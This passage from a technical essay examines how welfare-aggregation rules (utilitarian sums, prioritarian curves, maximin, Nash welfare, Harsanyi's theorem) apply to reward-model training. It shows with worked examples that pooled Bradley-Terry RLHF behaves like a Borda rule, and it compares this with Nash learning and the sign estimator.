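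Maximin ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person. The philosopher John Rawls made a version of it famous as a principle of justice. Maximin favours Y, where the worst-off user gets 4 rather than 1, but it would also favour giving all three users 1.1 over giving them 9, 5 and 1. The square-root sum would not, because prioritarianism allows large enough benefits to better-off people to outweigh a small benefit to the worst-off. Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaker. If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally badly off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on.

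Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is 45 under X and 100 under Y. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so Nash welfare ranks outcomes the same way as a prioritarian sum with $\phi=\log$. Equal proportional changes count equally, so doubling one person's utility from 1 to 2 exactly offsets halving another's from 10 to 5. If anyone's utility is zero, the product is zero regardless of the others' utilities.

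### From the sum to the minimum

A single formula covers most of these rules. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use the power mean,

$$W_p(a)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(a)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

with the geometric mean, $(u_1u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}$, filling the gap at $p=0$. Utilities have to be positive. Lower values of $p$ give more priority to people who are worse off:

| $p$ | Equivalent rule | X | Y |
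|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average (or total) | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| 1/2 | Square-root sum | 4.32 | 4.65 |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| −1 | Sum of $-1/u$ | 2.29 | 4.62 |
| towards −∞ | Maximin | 1 | 4 |

X and Y tie when $p$ is about 0.74. A developer who chooses 0.8 gets X and one who chooses 0.7 gets Y.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, apply the same family to a chatbot that can ask users what they want before it answers. Their parameter $\gamma$ equals $1-p$, so it is 0 for the utilitarian sum, 1 for Nash welfare and infinite for maximin. One experiment used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each person as liking only their top two. A simulated system asked about some of the ten and guessed the rest. Each user's utility started at 10 and fell by 0.3 for every question and 1 for every wrong guess. To maximise average utility, the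 system should ask four questions and otherwise guess what most people like, which serves people with unusual tastes badly. At $\gamma=5$ it should ask nine questions, and at $\gamma=10$ it should ask about all ten kinds.

### Comparable levels

Park and colleagues can use these formulas because they define utility as a count that means the same for everyone. Most preference data isn't comparable between people in this way. If we add 20 to the third user's utility under both options, X gives 9, 5 and 21, and Y gives 5, 5 and 24. Moving from X to Y still takes four points from the first user, leaves the second unchanged and gives the third three more. The sum still favours X, by 35 to 34. But the square-root sum switches from favouring Y to favouring X, by 9.82 to 9.37, and the product now favours X by 945 to 600. Maximin gives a tie at 5, which leximin breaks in favour of X.

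The change in the square-root sum's ranking is justified, because the third user is now the best-off of the three. But the developer can't tell from pairwise comparisons which situation they are in. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user who is three points better off with Y picks X over Y about 5% of the time, whether their utilities for X and Y are 1 and 4 or 21 and 24. The two situations therefore produce the same data, however many comparisons the developer collects.

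Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of utility differences, such as whether Ana gains more than Ben loses, from comparisons of levels, such as whether Ana is better off than Ben. Adding up utilities takes only the first kind. Maximin takes only the second. The requirements become clearer if we ask how we could rewrite people's utilities without changing a rule's ranking for a fixed population:

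| Rule | Harmless rewriting | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total or average | Add a different constant to each person's utilities | Comparable units |
| Maximin and leximin | Apply one increasing function to everybody's utilities | Comparable levels |
| Nash welfare | Multiply each person's utilities by their own positive number | A meaningful zero for each person |
| Square-root sum and other power means | Multiply everybody's utilities by the same positive number | Comparable units and levels, and a meaningful zero |

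The square-root sum is especially demanding, because adding 4 to everyone's utility under both options makes it favour X, while maximin still favours Y. Nash welfare is less demanding for ranking options, but we can't say that it favours the worse-off unless we can compare users' utility levels, because otherwise we don't know who the worse-off are. For example, multiplying the third user's utilities by 100 doesn't change the Nash ranking, but it puts that user at 100 under X, far above the others.

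Developers can fill the gap with an assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) sets the utility of an "outside option" to zero for every user. This has no effect on how average utility ranks the options. It would matter a lot in a square-root sum, because it would treat everyone as equally well off without the product, including people with no good alternative.

Armstrong and Mattei assume instead that all voters draw their utilities from the same distribution, so a ranking carries some information about levels. They prove that in large electorates the best rule on average then awards points for each ballot position, with the points depending on $p$. With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, maximizing the sum requires equally spaced points, as in the Borda rule. Maximizing Nash welfare requires the gap between second and last place to be twice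 the gap between first and second. In the earlier 23-voter election, scoring places 3, 2 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0 widens C's lead over B from 25–24 to 44–39, because fewer voters put C last. The Nash scoring protects people from getting their last choice, but it can't give priority to someone who is badly off under every option, because that person's ballot looks like anyone else's.

Harsanyi was more optimistic about making comparisons directly. If general psychological laws explain why people with different upbringings and temperaments enjoy different things, we can estimate how well off another person would be in a given position. He admitted that such estimates will often be wrong, especially for people from very different cultures, but he didn't think this made them meaningless. But these estimates require information about people's lives, and a record of which answer somebody preferred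 contains very little of that.

### When the number of people varies

Parfit's lecture considers only outcomes that contain the same people. When the number of people varies, prioritarians have to choose between a total and an average, just as utilitarians do. In the earlier choice between 100 people at 6 and 200 people at 4, the square roots add up to about 245 for the smaller population and 400 for the larger one, so the total form favours the larger population. The average form favours the smaller one, because its average square root is about 2.45, compared with 2 for the larger.

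Priority for the worse-off makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach, because it shrinks the value of excellent lives compared with barely good ones. If we simply add up welfare, more than a trillion people at welfare level 1 are needed to outrank ten billion at level 100. If we add up the square roots of welfare instead, just over 100 billion are enough.

The average form can still score an option higher when dissatisfied users leave, even though it is supposed to protect the worst-off user. If the third user in option X stops using the chatbot, the average square root rises from 2.08 to 2.62, and the minimum rises from 1 to 5.

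Adding a person with utility 2 doubles the product of utilities, and adding a person with utility one half halves it, so the neutral level is 1. The choice of unit determines which level of well-being counts as 1, so a developer who uses the product to compare groups of different sizes has picked a neutral level by accident. The geometric mean avoids this, but like the ordinary average, it rises when the worst-off user leaves.

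### When a model answers at random

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose option Z reverses X's utilities, giving the three users 1, 5 and 9. A chatbot that produces X half the time and Z half the time gives every user an expected utility of 5.

An ex ante prioritarian applies the curve to each person's expected utility. For the random mixture this gives $3\sqrt5=6.71$, which is better than Y at 6.47. An ex post prioritarian applies the curve to what people end up with in each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes. X and Z each score 6.24, so the mixture also scores 6.24, which is worse than Y. The mixture scores lower ex post because somebody is certain to end up at 1, even though it gives people equal chances.

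Park and colleagues use the ex post version and prove that a system which maximises it never needs to randomise, because the score of a mixture is an average of the scores of its possible answers, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. Under the ex ante version, randomising can help, as it does here.

How much this matters depends on what the developer applies the square root to. If each user asks thousands of questions, good and bad luck largely even out, and the two versions nearly agree as long as the square root applies to each user's long-run total. Applying it to each answer would penalise the mixture even though no user does badly in the end. Parfit raises the same issue about people's lives. We could give priority to those who are worse off over their whole lives or to those who are worse off now, and these may be different people, as when somebody rich has a painful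 illness.

Two examples that economists have used since the 1960s and 1980s, from Peter Diamond and Roger Myerson, help to separate these views. Here a fair coin decides what Ann and Ben get:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed winner | Ann 9, Ben 1 | Ann 9, Ben 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin picks the winner | Ann 9, Ben 1 | Ann 1, Ben 9 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Shared luck | Ann 9, Ben 9 | Ann 1, Ben 1 | 4.47 | 4 |

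An egalitarian who cares about outcomes prefers shared luck to letting the coin pick a winner, because shared luck always leaves Ann and Ben equal. Both prioritarian scores rank the two plans equally. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, takes this indifference to be a basic difference between priority and equality, and uses the example to make a stronger levelling-down objection. If tiny losses make only a tiny difference, the egalitarian must also prefer a version of shared luck that gives slightly less, say 8.9 or 0.9, even though both Ann and Ben would have better prospects if the coin picked a winner.

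Both prioritarian versions have problems. Suppose a chatbot with a single user can give that user either an even chance of utility 9 or 1, or 4.8 for certain. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 5, but the safe option has the higher ex post score, 2.19 to 2. The ex post version therefore ranks the option with the worse prospects for the user first, even though nobody else is affected. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised an objection of this kind in 2009. The ex ante version avoids this problem, but it ranks a coin toss between X and Z above both X and Z. After the coin lands, the same ranking favours tossing it again over accepting the result.

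### Harsanyi's theorem

Alignment researchers who add up utilities sometimes justify it with a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem is about gambles over outcomes for a fixed set of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the consistency conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
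2. The overall ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this ex ante Pareto.

It follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with positive weights.

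The mixture of X and Z shows why the premises rule out a curved function such as the square root. Suppose that the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The mixture gives each user an expected utility of 5, so it is as good for each user as getting 5 for certain. By the third premise, the mixture is therefore as good overall as the outcome (5, 5, 5). By the second premise, the value of the mixture is the average of the values of X and Z. So the value of (5, 5, 5) must be halfway between the values of (9, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 9). The plain sum meets this condition, since all three outcomes add up to 15. The square-root sum does not, because it gives 6.71 for (5, 5, 5) and 6.24 for the other two. The same condition applies to every pair of outcomes, and only weighted sums meet it in every case.

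The theorem doesn't require equal weights. If the third user counts double, X scores 16 and Y scores 18, so the theorem doesn't settle the choice between them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) point out in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that two of Harsanyi's results go by the same name. The first gives a weighted sum and makes no explicit use of interpersonal comparisons. To get an unweighted sum, the second adds impartiality and puts everyone's utilities on a common scale.

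In another of Harsanyi's arguments for equal weights, a person chooses for a society without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Their expected utility is then the average, which is 5 under X and 4.67 under Y. Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought people would follow maximin, which favours Y.

### Which premise prioritarians reject

Ex ante prioritarians reject the second premise. They hold that the mixture of X and Z is better than either, which conflicts with expected utility theory, where a gamble is never better than its best possible outcome. Diamond used an example like the coin toss that picks a winner to argue that a fair chance has value in itself.

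Ex post prioritarians reject the third. They would choose a certain 4.9 for each user over the mixture, even though the mixture gives all three users a higher expected utility, because the certain option has the higher ex post score (6.64 against 6.24). The economist Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend such choices by asking what we would do with full information. Whichever way the coin lands, one user will end up at 1. If the developer knew which one, a prioritarian would tell them to choose 4.9 for everybody. The developer doesn't know only which user it will be, and it is hard to see why that should change the choice.

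Utilitarians can answer that the developer would then impose on all three users an option that each has reason to refuse. I don't think either side can show that the other is inconsistent.

They disagree about whether to judge a gamble by what it offers each person beforehand or by how people will end up.

Prioritarians can't easily avoid the equal-weight theorem by dropping expected utility theory either. McCarthy and colleagues prove a version of the theorem without it, from weaker conditions that still require indifference between the three plans for Ann and Ben. But their result allows many different overall rankings. If the ranking of each person's prospects gives extra weight to bad results, the overall ranking can give extra weight to whoever is worst off, which many philosophers would call egalitarian.

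### Whether the theorem is about welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Suppose that 9, 5 and 1 measure the users' welfare, or how well their lives go, and that all three users are cautious enough to regard an even chance of 9 or 1 as no better than 4 for certain. The square root of welfare fits that attitude, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2, the square root of 4. If it also fits their other choices between gambles, their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is then the square-root sum, so it favours Y, and its ranking is utilitarian in terms of those utilities but prioritarian in terms of welfare.

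Sen concluded that the aggregation theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Weymark added that even the linearity depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because other scales represent the same preferences equally well.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply on Harsanyi's behalf. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They prove that welfare and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must then be the same apart from the unit and zero point, and that anyone else who accepts the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. This answers Sen, but it won't persuade a prioritarian, who has no reason to grant that the utilitarian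 observer's ranking can be extended in that way. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they aim to answer Sen's criticism, not to establish utilitarianism.

Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise scale. On this view, there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and using gambles to fix the scale was a reasonable way to make utilitarianism precise. If Greaves is right, prioritarians also need to specify a scale. McCarthy argues that the idea of giving a unit of welfare to the worse-off person is ambiguous until someone defines the unit, and doubts that our intuitions about such units are reliable.

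For a developer, the scale on which utilities are measured matters more than the label. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify maximising average utility across users, and describe the axioms as widely accepted. They acknowledge in a footnote that their own utilities concern certain outcomes, not gambles. This difference is larger than the footnote suggests, because their model infers utilities from how consistently a user picks one answer over another. If a user picks Y over X 95% of the time, the model puts Y's utility about three points above X's. That user could care deeply, or could just be a careful reader with a mild preference. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add these numbers only if they match the utilities that the same people's choices between gambles would reveal, and comparisons between pairs of answers don't test that.

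## The rule that standard reward-model training follows

When developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, in the simplest case they rank answers by the Borda rule, as if each annotator had cast a ballot. Harsanyi's theorem is about adding up utilities, but this method doesn't maximise total or average utility, nor does it give priority to the worse-off. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using this method even when they mean to take no position on how to combine preferences.

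### From the logistic loss to the Borda rule

Take a single prompt. Let $D(z)$ be the share of answer $z$ among the answers that developers sample for comparison, and let $P(y\succ z)$ be the proportion of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$ (one half if $y$ and $z$ are the same answer). Halpern and colleagues set out the proof for an idealised case in which developers know these proportions exactly and can give each answer any score. Training then minimises

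$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{y,z}D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Suppose we raise the score of $y$ slightly. Every comparison that $y$ wins against $z$ now adds less to the loss, which falls at the rate $1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Every comparison that $y$ loses adds more, at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Adding up these effects over all rivals gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

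At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of that chance. It equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$ is the same function for every answer and always increases with $t$. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher $r$. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying identity in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

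Suppose the 23 voters in the earlier election are annotators, and that answers A, B and C appear equally often. Their fitted scores are about −0.17, 0.06 and 0.12 respectively, so C comes first, as it did under the Borda rule. The model predicts that 51% of annotators prefer C to B, but 57% of them prefer B to C. Because the majority preferences form a cycle, a model that gives each answer a single score can't match the majority on every pair.

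C ranks first because it beats A by a wide margin. If A makes up less than 3/11 of the sampled answers, that margin counts for less and B overtakes C, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developers sampled. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores of other answers. The proposed remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires someone to decide which answers count as close.

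More data would not remove this dependence. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated utilities for groups of respondents in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They found that a different mix of options could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, including the top option for 136 of them. The calculation assumed unlimited comparisons, so small samples can't explain the result, though it used survey questions rather than chatbot answers.

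Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the size of the majority, so a 12 to 11 majority has the same effect as a unanimous vote. The same proof then applies with every $P(y\succ z)$ replaced by 1 or 0. If all answers appear equally often, the model ranks each one by how many others it beats, which is called the Copeland rule. A, B and C each beat one other answer, so they tie.

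### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the Borda rule and average utility disagree. Three equally common types of user want a summary, and their utilities are as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

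The medium summary has the lowest average utility, and therefore the lowest total, but ranks first under the Borda rule. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and treat it as a defect. A prioritarian might disagree, because the medium summary has the highest sum of square roots of utility and is the only one that leaves nobody at zero utility.

But helping the worse-off isn't why the medium summary wins under pooled training. If we add 20 to all the utilities of types 1 and 3, type 2 becomes by far the worst-off, and the short summary has the highest sum of square roots (10.94 against 10.17 for the medium one). The annotators still make the same choices, so the medium summary still wins under pooled training.

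### When a minority loses heavily

Aouad and colleagues describe a case that is harder to defend. Suppose a new answer makes 70% of people better off by 1 and 30% worse off by 10, compared with leaving things as they are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who gains 1 prefers the new answer 73.1% of the time, and someone who loses 10 almost never does. The pooled preference rate is

$$0.7\times\sigma(1)+0.3\times\sigma(-10)\approx0.512.$$

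The new answer wins, with a fitted score about 0.047 higher than the old answer's, but the average change in utility is $0.7-3=-2.3$.

Changing the size of the minority's loss shows what goes wrong:

| Loss to each of the 30% | Pooled preference for the new answer | Average change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | −29.3 |

Once the 30% reject the new answer almost every time, larger losses for them barely change the data. If more than about 68.4% of people gain 1, the new answer wins however much the others lose.

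The new answer is worse under both average and total aggregation, since 100 people would lose a net 230 between them. A prioritarian also needs to know how well off people are to begin with. If everyone starts at 20, the average square root falls from 4.47 to 4.16 and the minimum from 20 to 10, so a prioritarian would reject the new answer too. The same is true for any concave curve when everyone starts at the same level. The annotators would make the same choices if the people who gain started at 1 and those who lose started at 100. But the average square root would then rise from 3.70 to 3.84 and the minimum from 1 to 2, so prioritarians would accept the new answer.

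### Who gets less weight

Aouad and colleagues also derive a more general result. Suppose each answer has measurable features, such as how detailed and how warm it is, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of these features. Let $\beta_i$ be person $i$'s list of weights. If the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, the list of weights that training finds is proportional to the average of

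$$v_i\,\beta_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the average variance of person $i$'s choices. Someone who picks an answer with probability $p$ has a choice variance of $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for a person who is evenly torn and about 0.05 for a person who picks the same answer 95% of the time. People who choose consistently therefore get less weight, and they may be the ones who care most.

For example, suppose half the annotators put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on warmth, while the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on warmth. The first group has stronger preferences overall and chooses more consistently, so its $v_i$ is about 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the second group. (These figures assume that the differences in detail and warmth between responses are independent and standard normal.) Pooled training therefore rewards warmth nearly a quarter as much as detail, even though the average weights are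 1 on detail and 0 on warmth.

In Aouad and colleagues' formula, $v_i$ shrinks roughly in proportion as preferences get stronger, so the product $v_i\beta_i$ levels off above zero. This is a milder result than their conclusion that the people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. With a single feature, a person with a weight of 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence as a person with a weight of 1, and raising the weight to 1,000 adds hardly any more. People with strong preferences therefore get roughly one vote each. The 30% in the earlier example still have 30% of the votes, but their votes don't reflect how much they stand to lose.

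### Following a randomly drawn annotator

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery would. For each query, the lottery draws one of the people who labelled it and follows that person's choice.

The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the example of detail and warmth, and that the queries users send have the same mix as those in training. It also assumes that the model chooses between two answers with the probability given by the fitted scores, so it picks an answer with a slightly higher score only slightly more than half the time.

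Under these assumptions, the result follows from the same zero-derivative condition as the Borda proof. Here the condition requires the model's choices and the annotators' choices to have the same totals over all queries, with each query weighted by the difference in features between its two answers. A person's expected welfare is a weighted sum of these totals, so it must also be the same under the model's choices as under the annotators' choices.

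In the 70/30 case, a randomly drawn annotator picks the new answer 51.2% of the time, for an average change in utility of about −1.18. Tossing a coin would give −1.15. If developers tune the chatbot with $\beta=100$ in the earlier RLHF formula, the gap of 0.047 multiplies the odds of the new answer by about 110. A chatbot that started with even odds would then give the new answer 99% of the time, and the average change would be close to the full −2.3. The lottery therefore describes a model that samples from its fitted probabilities, but a heavily optimised chatbot can do much worse.

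If each annotator always answers a given query the same way, and all annotators are equally likely to label it, the lottery is what economists call a random dictatorship. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting average welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. The worst cases resemble the 70/30 example, with a few people who care a great deal and a majority who care slightly.

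They found no such extreme conflict in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data did worse under pooled RLHF than they would have if the model had chosen at random. Some also did worse than random under the rule that maximised average welfare, so switching the target from votes to average welfare would not protect everyone. A floor on each person's welfare would, but it would somewhat lower the average.

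### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda proof assumes that each answer's score can be set separately. Real reward models compute every score from one shared set of parameters, which lets them score answers that nobody has compared. But sharing parameters can also make a model rank one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first, which no standard voting rule allows.

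Halpern and colleagues present a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and others for reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. For the logistic loss, and for a broad family of similar ones, there are cases in which every annotator prefers one answer and the trained model scores the other higher. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
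| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.1 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| S | 10 | 10 |

Suppose 60% of annotators gain 1 from each unit of detail and the other 40% lose 1, while everyone gains 0.1 from each unit of warmth. All the annotators compare all six pairs and always pick the answer they like better. Everyone prefers Q to P, because Q is slightly warmer and otherwise the same. In each of the other five pairs, 60% pick the more detailed answer.

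Minimising the logistic loss gives a weight of about 0.22 on detail and −0.18 on warmth, so P scores higher than Q. The negative weight on warmth comes from the comparisons of R and S with P. Both beat P with 60% of the votes, although S has ten times as much detail as R. A weight on detail that predicts 60% for R would predict 98% for S. S also has a lot of warmth, so a negative weight on warmth lowers its prediction. The unanimous preference for Q favours a higher weight on warmth, but P and Q differ so little that this preference has almost no effect on the fit.

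The lottery result equates the trained model with a randomly drawn annotator only in their total effect over all six pairs. In the example, such an annotator would always choose Q over P, while the model chooses P slightly more than half the time.

The theorem covers a simplified case, since annotators rarely agree perfectly and developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended it to richer kinds of reward model.

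### Why comparisons don't reveal average utility

A different training method can't fully solve the problem, because the data don't contain enough information. In the 70/30 population, 51.2% of comparisons favour the new answer, even though it lowers average utility by 2.3. The percentage would be the same in a population where everybody gains 0.047 from the new answer, which raises average utility by that amount. A developer couldn't distinguish between these populations with any number of anonymous comparisons.

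The cause is the curve that links utility to choice. If the chance of picking an answer rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the pooled rate would give the average difference. But the logistic curve flattens out, so the pooled rate also depends on the spread of opinion. If everyone gains 1 from an answer, 73% of comparisons favour it. If half the people gain 3 and the other half lose 1, the average gain is still 1, but only 61% of comparisons favour it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two types of user, no method can always learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous curve links utility to choice. They also show that knowing which pairs of judgments came from the same person helps, because those pairs carry some information about the spread.

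Identifying the annotators wouldn't make a prioritarian rule possible, because choices don't reveal utility levels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank answers the same way whatever constant we add to each person's utilities. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare. They adopt the equally weighted average as the natural choice among weighted sums, but acknowledge that choosing the weights is a social and political question. Their proof shows which rules choice data can support, but it isn't a moral argument against the others. A developer who wanted to give priority to the worse-off could collect different data.

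### How much average utility a method can lose

Some methods still get closer to the best average than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$. A larger $\eta$ means choices follow utility more closely. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

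If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose best answer can't be found from pairwise comparisons. Suppose people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, which makes $\eta$ about 4.6 and the bound about 2.34. About 10.5% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. The few who strongly prefer A offset the many who slightly prefer something else, so every pair of answers splits the votes evenly. A has an average utility of about 0.105, compared with 0.045 for each of the others, but no method can identify A from the votes. If there are many answers, a guess will almost always be wrong.

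The results for particular methods, when $\eta$ is large, are roughly these:

| Method | Free to move away from the starting model | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |

RLHF can do especially badly in the last column because the answers that people compare can differ from the answers that the chatbot can give. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer C, but the chatbot has to stay close to the starting model, which almost never produces C. In practice, the chatbot can only choose between A and B. Their scores depend mainly on how each fares against C, which is a poor guide to whether A or B is better for people. Gölz and colleagues show that the ratio can be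 unlimited if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain correlated ways. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning compares answers in pairs, using the proportion of people who prefer one to the other, instead of giving each answer a single score. It treats answering as a game in which two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer more people prefer wins by the size of the majority. The method looks for a mix of answers that doesn't lose this game on average, whatever the other player does. In practice, developers approximate this mix by training a model against versions of itself. Despite its name, Nash learning is unrelated to Nash welfare.

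In the 23-voter example, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The unbeatable mix produces A 3/11 of the time, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against a rival who always answers A, the mix loses by one vote when it produces B and wins by seven when it produces C. These cancel out because it produces B seven times as often as C. The mix also breaks even against a rival who always answers B or always answers C. The Borda winner, C, makes up only 9% of the mix's answers.

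Nash learning always chooses an answer that beats every other by a majority, so it also chooses the new answer in the 70/30 case. That case fits a scale from 0 to 1 if the 30% have a utility of 1 under the old answer and 0 under the new one, and the 70% have a utility of 0 under the old and 0.1 under the new. Average utility is then 0.3 under the old answer and 0.07 under the new one, a ratio of 4.3. Here $\eta$ is 10, so the guarantee allows a ratio of up to 5. Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee, but that guarantee still allows outcomes that total and average aggregation both reject.

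### Average utility as a yardstick

Distortion measures every method against average (or equivalently total) utility, which is an ethical assumption. In the example with the hidden answer A, a method that fails to find A has a distortion of 2.3. But judged by the average square root of utility, that method's answer is better than A. This average is about 0.20 for each of the other answers and about 0.10 for A, because the other answers give a little to many people who would otherwise have nothing.

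A ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities in the 70/30 case, the averages become 1.3 and 1.07, and the ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.2, although nobody's gains or losses have changed. The result therefore depends partly on the assumption that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, which implies an interpersonal comparison.

Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is "necessary, but not sufficient" for success with a varied population, and suggest that later work could measure fairness. A prioritarian would dispute that high average utility is necessary.

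### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep average utility as the goal but change the loss function. Their sign estimator finds the scores that minimise the number of answer pairs ranked differently from the annotator's ranking. The loss no longer depends on the size of the gap between two scores, only on which score is higher.

This works if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who values an answer more than average by some amount, somebody else values it less by the same amount. If two answers have the same average utility, symmetry means that as many people prefer one as prefer the other. Raising the average utility of one answer then lifts its share of the vote above half, so the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility. In the example of detail and warmth, the two groups deviate from the average by equal and opposite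 amounts, so the sign estimator correctly puts no weight on warmth.

The 70/30 case lacks this symmetry because a large group gains a little and a small group loses a lot. The new answer wins 51.2% of the votes, so the sign estimator also ranks it first.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a list of feature weights to each person's estimated preferences and treated the average of these lists as the truth. They then sampled individual choices and tried to recover that average. The angle between the recovered weights and the true ones was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° would be perfect. The sign estimator also reduced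 the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%, and from 18% to 11% when the researchers magnified the disagreement between people twelvefold.

The experiments didn't impose symmetry on the simulated people, so the method can help even when its main assumption doesn't hold exactly. But a language model supplied the preferences, and the utilities came from the same kind of model that the estimator assumes. Real annotators could differ in ways that neither captures, including the lopsided conflicts in which the method fails. The estimator recovers only the direction of the average weights, and for more general utilities only the order of the answers. RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so two reward models that rank every answer the same way can still produce different chatbots.

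## Who is counted, and with what weight

Before developers fit scores to anyone's preferences, they decide whose preferences to include, how to find out what those people value, and how to combine the results, including how much each person's preferences should count. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

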